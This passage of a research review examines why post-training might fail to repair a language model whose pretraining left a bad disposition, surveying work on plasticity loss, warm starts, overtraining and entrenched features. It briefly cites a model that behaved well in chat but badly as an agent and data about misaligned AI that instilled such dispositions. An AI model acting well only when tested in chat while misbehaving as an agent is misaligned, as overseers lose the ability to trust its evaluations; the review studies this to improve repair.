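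The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers also use to train language models on human feedback. When the team changed the floor's friction every two million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. In reinforcement learning, the network's own behaviour determines the data it learns from, so the training data keep changing even when the task stays the same.

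The team's remedy is called continual backpropagation. It adds a small amount of random replacement to ordinary training. After each update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, *u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and the *w* are its outgoing weights.
2. It counts the units that have gone more than a set number of updates without replacement, multiplies this count by a tiny replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
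3. When the total passes 1, it picks the least useful of these units and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets the outgoing ones to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb the rest of the network, and resets its usefulness and age to zero.

Without the age limit in the second step, the algorithm would immediately replace each new unit, since its usefulness starts at zero. Replacement is rare even so. In the 100-class experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates. This was still enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity there. In the ImageNet experiment, a simple penalty on large weights also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, although continual backpropagation did best.

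These results show that plasticity loss can be severe but isn't inevitable, and they leave open whether to expect it in a language model after pretraining. Dohare and colleagues write that it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and a language model goes through only a few training stages.

### Agents that never recover from a bad start

A network can lose the ability to learn without going through a long sequence of tasks. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that reinforcement learners can overfit their first experiences so badly that they can't benefit from later ones. They had an agent collect 100 data points while controlling a simulated four-legged robot, trained it on those points for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps.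 Agents aren't trained this way in practice, but an agent also failed when trained with nine updates per step instead of the usual one.

Nikishin and colleagues then gave a freshly initialised copy of the agent the data that the second failing agent had collected. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, but the original network couldn't use them. This kind of evidence would separate plasticity loss from inadequate repair data, since the data stayed the same and only the state of the network differed.

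The cure was to reset part of the network from time to time while keeping the stored experience. For an agent that plays Atari video games, the team reinitialised only the last of five layers, and its score rose from 0.38 to 0.48. For one that controls simulated bodies from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers, and the score rose from 569 to 762. They reset a third agent completely, since it had only about three layers, and its score went from 501 to 656. (All these scores are averages over the middle half of the results.)

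Resets worked because the agents could relearn from their stored data. When the team periodically emptied the store, performance suffered badly. A language model's equivalent of the store is its pretraining corpus, so a complete reset would mean repeating pretraining. Resetting only the last layers would take much less compute, but it would leave in place whatever the earlier layers had learned, possibly including the bad disposition.

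### What changes inside the network

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for plasticity loss. One is that units stop responding. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. If the sum is negative for every input, the output is always zero. The gradient that determines how the unit's incoming weights change is then zero too, so those weights stop changing.

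Dohare and colleagues counted such dead units by checking which ones output zero for every one of 2,000 sample images. Over a sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to 25% of the units died. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, the share soon reached about 60%.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a graded measure instead. They divide a unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer and call the unit dormant if the result is at or below a chosen threshold. For example, a unit that averages 0.01 in a layer that averages 0.5 scores 0.02 and counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.025. When they trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell. When they shuffled the labels during training, the number jumped at each shuffle. They also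 took a game-playing agent with many dormant units and trained it to imitate a better agent. The agent got worse, while a fresh network given the same training kept improving.

Growing weights may also make a network less able to learn. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations to a standard range. In such a network, doubling all the weights may leave the output unchanged, but an update of a given size then changes the weights by a smaller proportion. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate, which is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam, where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the norm, or overall size, of the weights. If the norm doubles, the effective rate falls to a quarter in the first case and to half in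 the second. Researchers can track this mechanism by measuring the norm or the average absolute weight, which rose steadily in the scrambled-digit experiment as accuracy fell.

The units in a layer can also become redundant. To measure this, one records a layer's outputs for many inputs as a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which describe how strongly the outputs extend in each independent direction. With *pₖ* = σ*ₖ*/Σσ as each direction's share of the total, the effective rank is

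exp(−Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*).

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is only about 1.2. Dohare and colleagues suggest that training on each task leaves a low-rank solution, which is a poor starting point for the next task. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) argues from a mathematical analysis that such compression helps a network generalise on a fixed task but also causes some loss of plasticity, because it steers the network into regions of weight space that gradient descent can't leave.

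The last main candidate is curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes it. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply bending direction, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue indicates how hard the loss is to minimise. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Plain gradient descent overshoots and diverges in the first direction unless the step size is below 2/100, and with steps that small, each update removes less than 2% of the remaining error in the second.

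Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, tested whether training itself makes curvature worse. They started two networks from the same weights. One followed gradient descent on a changing task, and the other took steps of the same length in random directions. They then measured each network's curvature on a new, random target. Curvature increased in both, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained network. Gradients for different inputs also began to conflict in the trained network, but not in the other, so that reducing the error on one input increased it on another.

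### Why no single mechanism is enough

In the same work, Lyle and colleagues tested four of the proposed explanations on 128 reinforcement-learning agents trained on simple image tasks. They regularly paused each agent, trained a copy for 2,000 steps on new random targets and recorded the remaining loss. A lower loss meant a more plastic network. They compared this measure of plasticity with the agent's weight norm, the rank of its features, the number of its inactive units and the rank of its weight matrices. Each of the four quantities correlated positively with plasticity in one learning problem and negatively in another. For instance, agents with larger weights lost more plasticity when trained on photographs but slightly less when trained on handwritten digits.

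The team considered curvature the better explanation. Networks from later in training reduced their loss on a new target more slowly, but their loss didn't level off at a higher value, as it would have if they had become trapped in bad solutions. A slow network might therefore still reach the target with more training. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) also favours curvature. It reports that networks lose plasticity even with leaky ReLU, which keeps units from dying by letting a small signal through when their input is negative.

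A mechanism can be one of several causes of plasticity loss even if its correlation with plasticity changes sign. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen with weight growth. Large weights slow learning, but a network whose units have all died stops updating, so its weights stop growing. It ends up with moderate weights and no plasticity. Across many networks, weight norm would therefore look like a poor predictor of plasticity loss, even though large weights harm learning in some of them.

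In their 2024 work, Lyle and colleagues identify several mechanisms of plasticity loss that can operate independently, including two that had received little attention. In one, some units receive only positive inputs and pass them on unchanged, so they still learn but add nothing to what the network can represent. In the other, training a network to predict numbers with a large average value makes it worse at learning new targets afterwards. Because blocking one mechanism doesn't stop the others, the researchers recommend combining safeguards. Layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights left almost no plasticity loss in a range of artificial tasks. But the right combination seems to depend on the setting. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation made plasticity loss worse in their scrambled-digit experiment.

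Abrupt changes do more damage than gradual ones. In one of the 2024 experiments, a network memorised random labels for a set of photographs while the team repeatedly replaced labels. For the same total number of changes, replacing 1% of the labels at a time did very little harm, whereas replacing all of them at once caused a steep decline. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds that the problem shrinks when tasks change gradually. Alignment repair is probably closer to the milder case, because it changes how a model behaves in some situations, while the model's grammar and most of its factual knowledge remain correct.

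Wider networks also lost less plasticity in the 2023 experiments, although even the widest that fitted on a single graphics processor lost some.

Because the mechanisms vary, a developer can't diagnose plasticity loss by counting dead units or measuring weights. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) shows this formally with constructed examples in which some widely used indicators fail to predict whether a network can still be trained. It proposes a measure called optimisation readiness, which correctly ranked checkpoints on two standard test problems. Training a copy of the network on something new is still a more direct test.

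### Warm starts

So far, the main worry has been that a network can't reduce its error on new data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a different problem. They trained networks on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until training converged, and then continued on the full set, which is called a warm start. For comparison, they trained fresh networks on the full set. The table gives accuracy on images that none of the networks had seen.

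| Network and optimiser | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, plain gradient descent | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

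The warm-started residual network fitted its training images as well as the fresh one did, so only its generalisation suffered. The first half of the data came from the same source as the rest, yet a few passes over it were enough to cause damage. Logistic regression hardly suffered, probably because its loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The gap also depended on the task. On photographs of house numbers, the residual network trained with Adam scored 93.5% after a warm start and 93.6% after a fresh one.

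Ash and Adams tried to close the gap by testing every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, allowing the two rounds of training to use different settings. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little relation to their starting weights. They seem to have recovered by forgetting the first round. A language model that recovered this way would lose much of what it had learned in pretraining.

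Their better solution, shrink and perturb, changes each weight once before the second round:

θ ← λθ + *p*, where 0 < λ < 1 and *p* is a small random number drawn from a normal distribution.

When λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 with noise of 0.01 gives 0.31, and a weight of −0.20 with noise of −0.02 gives −0.14.

Shrinking keeps most of what the network has learned but makes it less confident. In a three-layer ReLU network without normalisation or constant terms, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. Scores of 5 and 2 for two classes become 1.08 and 0.43. The first class still scores higher, but the probability the network assigns to it falls from 95% to 66%. This raises the loss on familiar images and the gradients they produce. In an ordinary warm start, the new images produce much larger gradients than the old ones, and Ash and Adams think this imbalance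 causes the poor generalisation. When they supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images and applied the method with λ = 0.6 before each round, the network matched the accuracy of freshly initialised networks and trained much faster.

Another explanation, from Lyle and colleagues (2025), is that the warm-started network's internal features change too little when the new data arrive. They compare this with grokking, in which a network memorises its training data early and learns to generalise only much later, once its features change. To trigger such a change, they held the weight norm fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second round. Networks that had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 then all reached the same final accuracy. Raising the learning rate while letting the weights grow changed the features less and worked less well. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods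 in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that restarting the learning rate almost closes both the warm-start gap and a similar gap that follows early training on degraded data.

These findings suggest that the original gap was due in large part to how Ash and Adams trained their networks. They used a constant learning rate and no data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports that a warm start does not harm generalisation under standard training methods, including augmentation. This held for networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned networks and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses.

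The gap is harder to remove when the early data are wrong as well as incomplete. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, first trained networks on small subsets of four image collections with some labels replaced by random ones, and then on the full, correctly labelled sets. All the networks fitted the correct labels almost perfectly, but those that had started with more wrong labels did worse on new images. In the hardest condition, where the first round used 10% of the images and half the labels were random, augmentation helped a lot but didn't close the gap. A version of shrink and perturb that moved the weights 80% of the way back to their initial values worked best, especially when combined with augmentation and a weight penalty.

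### Which loss would look like a failed repair

Lee and colleagues distinguish trainability, the ability to fit new data, from generalisability, the ability to do well on unseen examples after fitting that data. A network can lose generalisability and keep trainability. The researchers applied four methods designed to preserve trainability to their warm-started networks. All four made the training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on new images. Weight size, the share of active units and feature rank didn't consistently predict that accuracy.

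Reinforcement learning shows the same split. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalisation fixed the loss of training performance but had inconsistent effects on generalisation. Combining it with a gentle form of shrink and perturb addressed both problems. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that a network must be able to update its weights effectively to gain anything useful from new data, but that this ability doesn't guarantee its gains will carry over to new situations.

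If a language model had lost trainability, a developer would easily notice during training. The model's loss on the repair data would stay high, it would keep giving bad answers even to the prompts in that data, and it would probably struggle to learn ordinary assistant skills too.

Loss of generalisability looks much more like a failed alignment repair. Training loss on the repair data falls as expected, and the model passes the standard test but fails the transfer test. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which behaved well in chat but badly as an agent, shows this pattern, though other explanations fit equally well. Lee and colleagues' experiment is the closest analogue outside language models, because the network was trained first on wrong labels and then on correct ones, and it fitted the correct ones without getting their full benefit.

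This loss would also be easy to miss when testing the plasticity explanation. A researcher who only compares how fast the damaged model and its control learn an unrelated task may find no difference. To detect the loss, the researcher also has to train both models until they fit the task equally well, then compare them on new examples of it.

A more basic problem with applying these results to repair is that most of the experiments compare a trained network with a fresh one, while a matched control has had just as much pretraining as the damaged model. If long training alone reduces plasticity, both models have lost the same amount, and that loss can't explain the difference between them. Plasticity loss can explain a failed repair only if the harmful data reduced the ability to learn more than ordinary data would have.

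Lee and colleagues' results show that this is possible, since wrong labels did more harm than correct ones. But in their hardest condition half of the labels were random, which forces a network to memorise them. The documents about misaligned AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment were a tiny share of the text and described a consistent pattern of behaviour. It isn't clear why such text would make a network worse at learning in general.

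The amount of repair data also matters. Ash and Adams trained networks on one set of images and then on varying amounts of another. The earlier training often improved generalisation when the second set was small, but as the set grew, there was frequently a point beyond which a fresh network did better. Language models get so little post-training data that they are probably below that point.

The 2025 account of warm starts resembles the entrenched representation explanation, since in both, old features survive because later training doesn't replace them. Training the network on an unrelated task can still distinguish the two explanations, because only a warm-start deficit should affect whatever the network learns next. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of plasticity in large language models would be too expensive, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues have since measured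 it in language models directly.

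## Do large language models lose plasticity?

Small language models lose plasticity if they train for long enough. The loss is slight and starts later in larger models, so it isn't clear how many models in use it affects. A better-known problem, in which long pretraining leaves a model worse after fine-tuning, probably has a different main cause. The model can still learn, but fine-tuning destroys more of what it had already learned.

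### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

The most direct evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new English text. After each cycle of eight languages, they tested the model's plasticity by training a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, about as much text as in a real instruction-tuning run. Training lasted up to 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

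During the Vietnamese training, the team measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 updates and computed the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A fast learner has a smaller area because its loss drops early. The change after cycle *k*, in per cent, is

100 × (AUC*ₖ* / AUC₁ − 1),

so a positive number means that the model learns Vietnamese less well than it did after the first cycle.

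At first, more training mostly helped, since knowledge of other languages carries over to Vietnamese. The area shrank by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest one. But it eventually began to grow in every model. The growth began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. In the 27-million-parameter model, the area was back at its first-cycle level after 320 billion tokens and kept growing.

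These effects are small. The reported areas are around 3, about the size of an average loss per token, so a 1% increase means the model gives the correct next token roughly 3% less probability during the Vietnamese training. The language a model had read just before the test mattered about as much. In the three smallest models, the area differed by 1.7 to 2.0% between the most and least helpful languages. These differences often hid the loss of plasticity, so the researchers located its onset using only tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which help with Vietnamese about equally.

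The slowdown seems to come from the weights. The team reset the optimiser before each language and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so neither leftover optimiser state nor a falling learning rate explains it. The slowdown also occurs without abrupt changes of language. When the three smallest models trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages, they too eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages changed in sequence. The two starting levels come from different points in training, though, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much the changes of language matter.

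None of the usual internal warning signs tracked the loss of plasticity. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the model was losing plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, it grew through the first seven cycles while learning improved. Nearly inactive units accumulated in both models and eventually made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, their share stopped rising after the fifth cycle even though the model kept getting worse.

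The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They counted heads that spread their attention almost evenly over the text and heads that concentrated it on very few tokens. Concentrated heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one, although both lost plasticity. The number of heads with evenly spread attention rose before plasticity loss began in one model and after it began in another.

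*Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes a measure based on how far a network can reduce its loss on random labels, and reports that this measure predicts later learning better than existing indicators do.

### When larger models would reach the onset

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the eight onsets:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of tasks, each consisting of 5 billion tokens in one language, before plasticity begins to fall. For a billion parameters, *P*^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The table compares the formula with the data and extends it to three larger sizes.

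| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tasks) | Onset from the formula (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 | 22 billion |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 | 47 billion |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 | 93 billion |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 | 124 billion |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 160 billion |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 | 230 billion |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 | 282 billion |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 692 billion |
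| 1 billion | – | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | – | 1,800 | 9 trillion |
| 70 billion | – | 12,000 | 60 trillion |

The 70-billion-parameter model in the last row is about 220 times as large as the largest model tested, so 60 trillion tokens is a very rough guess. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law and gives about 126 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters, though it was worse at predicting each model's result from the other seven.

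The choice of curve matters because the team concludes from the exponent that scale has diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.83, doubling the number of parameters delays the onset by a factor of only 1.8. But the standard error is 0.10, so the exponent is less than two standard errors below 1, the value at which the onset would grow in proportion to size. The conclusion that larger models lose plasticity later is therefore safer than any estimate of how much later.

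The formula agrees with earlier results on larger models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported that a one-billion-parameter model did worse after fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on more than about 2.5 trillion tokens. They didn't see this in seven-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Some models have already passed the predicted onset. The formula puts it at about 10 trillion tokens for a model the size of Llama 3 8B, which Springer and colleagues say was pretrained on 15 trillion. However, the agreement is meaningful only if both teams measured the same thing, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

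### Overtraining: unable to learn, or too easily changed?

Springer and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. It did no better overall than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The team calls this catastrophic overtraining.

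The scores alone don't show whether the model had become worse at learning. ARC mostly tests what the model knew before fine-tuning, so a lower score suggests that it forgot more. AlpacaEval tests what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, but the model also needs its older knowledge to answer well.

To find the cause, the team trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. For the same amount of noise, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. They also lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. At first, the gain from extra pretraining outweighed the growing damage, but eventually the damage exceeded the gain.

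A simple theoretical model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Let σ*ₙ* be the strength of the *n*th feature, *d* the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise added to each weight after pretraining. Learning the feature removes an error of σ*ₙ*², but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which costs 2*d*γ²σ*ₙ*. The loss after noise therefore changes by about

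(2*d*γ² − σ*ₙ*)σ*ₙ*.

Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 then lowers the loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. The network learns weak features last, so pretraining eventually reaches a point where each new feature raises the loss.

In this model, fine-tuning changes each feature's strength to the one the new task requires, and the pretraining loss grows by roughly the square of the change. Features the network hasn't learned by the end of pretraining stay at zero. Longer pretraining therefore lets fine-tuning adjust more features, which makes the network lose more of its performance on the pretraining task. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays this harm, but the network then learns the new task less well.

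Evidence from real language models also supports the explanation. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude that overtrained models learn new features more readily and forget old ones more. They trace this to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Plain gradient descent tends to settle where the sharpness is about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model move into sharper regions. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001, for example, raises 2/η from 2,000 to 20,000. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness and forgetting both jumped when the rate began to fall.

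This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, but Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models of one and eight billion parameters without lowering the learning rate after warm-up. These models did better after fine-tuning than models trained with the usual schedule, even when they had done worse before fine-tuning. Falling learning rates may not be the only cause. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pretraining were more fragile.

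Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate learning from forgetting more cleanly by comparing models that have learned the new task equally well. They approximate forgetting as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move in fine-tuning and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the weights move the same distance, halving the curvature should therefore halve the forgetting. They pretrained some models with a method that favours regions where the loss has low curvature, and others in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned both on computer code. At the same loss on code, the loss on general text had risen by 0.5 in an ordinary 60-million-parameter model and by 0.1 in one pretrained with the method. Using the method only for the last 50 billion tokens of a one-billion-parameter model's training reduced forgetting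 by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

The way a model is fine-tuned also affects how much overtraining harms it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less harm in OLMo-1B when the training moved gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or when some pretraining text stayed in the mixture throughout.

Some evidence also points to impaired learning. Even with the best learning rate for each of Springer and colleagues' small models, long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task in two of six cases, both classification tasks. In four of the six, it increased the loss on general text. Overall, growing sensitivity explains overtraining better than an inability to learn does. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, but Rofin and colleagues describe it as a shift towards more plasticity.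 The Vietnamese experiment is better evidence of reduced learning, because it measures progress on a new language and its constant learning rate rules out the suspected cause of overtraining.

### Worse base models that fine-tune better

If ordinary pretraining makes models harder to adapt, different settings might prevent it. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update:

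θ ← θ′ − ηλθ,

where θ is the weight before the update, θ′ is the weight after the usual gradient step, η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Developers commonly use λ = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0004, this removes 0.004% of a weight per update, and λ = 1 removes ten times as much.

The team pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter in most cases and 140 in one group. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety. The best value for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was above 0.1 in every group, at 1.0 for the models with 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for those with 140. The table shows three models from the 140-token group, each with about 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens of pretraining.

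| Weight decay | Pretraining validation loss | Base model's accuracy on general benchmarks | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | Best |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Noticeably better than with 0.1 |

A developer who chose the base model with the lowest loss would have picked the one that performed worst after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay also helped when the researchers varied the learning rate in pretraining and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning. But the best weight decay value was lower for models trained on more data, and the researchers warn that in very long pretraining runs, the harm to the base model might outweigh the gain in plasticity.

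Han and colleagues define plasticity as performance after fine-tuning, which depends on where a model starts as well as on how well it learns. They found that stronger weight decay also made the base models' internal features easier to read with a simple classifier, and they suggest that fine-tuning may then only have to refine features that are already there. If so, the models do better because they start ahead, and they might learn an entirely new skill no faster than models trained with weaker decay. The experiment shows that weight decay caused the improvement, but not whether it did so by giving the models a better starting point or by making them learn better.

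### Does it matter what the earlier training was about?

Most of these experiments vary the length or method of training, whereas a damaged model and its matched control differ only in what they were trained on. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that training content can also affect later learning.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trained language models further on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research. The models became slower at learning mathematics, programming and general question answering, but not at learning more PubMed text. The team traced part of the slowdown to the readout, the matrix *W* that turns the network's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the training signal *g* at the output is +0.8 for that token and negative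 for the others. This signal has to pass through the readout to reach the earlier layers. The researchers measure how strongly it gets through as the average of

‖*W*ᵀ*g*‖² / ‖*g*‖².

During PubMed training, this quantity fell for the three other tasks but not for PubMed. Restoring the old readout recovered part of the lost learning, and it helped most where the quantity had fallen furthest (a rank correlation of 0.83). So training on a narrow range of text can make a model slower to learn different material, and the slowdown may not show up on familiar material.

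*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares two copies of a model that received identical rewards. The rewards depended on the model's own answers for only one copy, and that copy then learned a new task faster. The result held for other starting models and at a larger size. A difference in earlier training can therefore change how fast a model learns later, even when the amount of training and the rewards are equal.

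Neither study used harmful data. The models in the PubMed study trained only on PubMed text in that stage, while Tice and colleagues mixed their documents about misaligned AI into a general corpus. Training on a high concentration of harmful text shortly before post-training might slow repair, but no experiment has tested this.

### What this means for repair

All these experiments measure learning in general, such as predicting Vietnamese, following instructions or solving problems. None tests whether training can repair a damaged disposition. The safety task of Han and colleagues comes closest. They mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 harmful requests. Stronger weight decay in pretraining helped here too. But these models had no particular damage to undo, so the result shows only that models pretrained with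 stronger weight decay learn safe answers better.

General plasticity loss also probably doesn't explain the best-documented case of lasting damage. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same amount of training, about a sixteenth of what the formula predicts is needed for plasticity loss to begin in models of that size. Very long pretraining could make every model somewhat harder to repair, but an effect of one or two per cent would matter only where the repair data were already barely sufficient.

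An overtrained model's sensitivity to fine-tuning might make it easier to repair than a model with less pretraining, if the bad disposition is one of the things that fine-tuning easily disturbs. But the same sensitivity would put its good dispositions and general abilities at risk. To protect those abilities, Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that still teaches the new task, because it leaves more of the pretrained features intact. In a damaged model, those features may include the ones behind the bad behaviour, so a developer who follows this advice could preserve the damage too.

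## Explanation two: the old representations stay in place

A damaged model that can still learn may have an entrenched representation, meaning post-training changed when the model uses an old feature but left the feature mostly intact. Researchers have found this pattern inside several small models. It is less clear that the pattern explains why a damaged model ends up worse than its matched control, because the control usually has most of the same features.

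### Why training would leave a feature alone

Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so it falls just as much when a bad feature stops firing as when the feature disappears. A toy network with two weights shows how the first outcome can come about. Let *v* be the strength of a feature that produces bad behaviour and *g* the strength of a switch that turns it on, so that the amount of bad behaviour is *gv*. Training the behaviour away means minimising

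½(*gv*)².

Suppose *v* starts at 3 and *g* at 1. The gradient is *gv*² = 9 for the switch and *g*²*v* = 3 for the feature, so the switch initially moves three times as fast. If the steps are small, *v*² − *g*² stays at its starting value of 8. Training ends when *g* reaches 0, which leaves *v* at √8, or about 2.83. The bad behaviour is gone, but the feature has kept 94% of its strength. More of the same training would change nothing, because the gradient for *v* is zero once *g* is zero.

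The outcome depends on the starting values. If the switch had started at 3 and the feature at 1, training would have removed the feature and left the switch. In a real network, there are three reasons to expect the switch to change more. Pretraining builds the feature over trillions of tokens. The feature also often has legitimate uses, since a model needs some representation of deception to summarise a crime novel. Finally, many post-training methods penalise large changes to the model.

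### A wrapper over an old skill

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) looked for such switches in models whose skills the researchers had chosen. They trained small transformers on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter appeared, and for some models that letter was nearly always *a*. The team then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could therefore get many answers right by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

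Many of the models seem to have done this. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons from a fine-tuned model made it better at counting *a*'s again and worse at the new task. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, could also recover the number of *a*'s from the middle of the network. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper because fine-tuning added a small, local correction on top of the old skill and left the skill itself working.

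The wrappers were clearest when the learning rate in fine-tuning was a hundredth of its average in pretraining. At a tenth, the probes recovered the old count less well in some models. In a related test on transformers that the team had programmed directly, the attention heads stopped attending to the old letter only if the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. So fine-tuning is likely to produce a wrapper when the learning rate is low and the data contains a shortcut, but other training can change the old representations.

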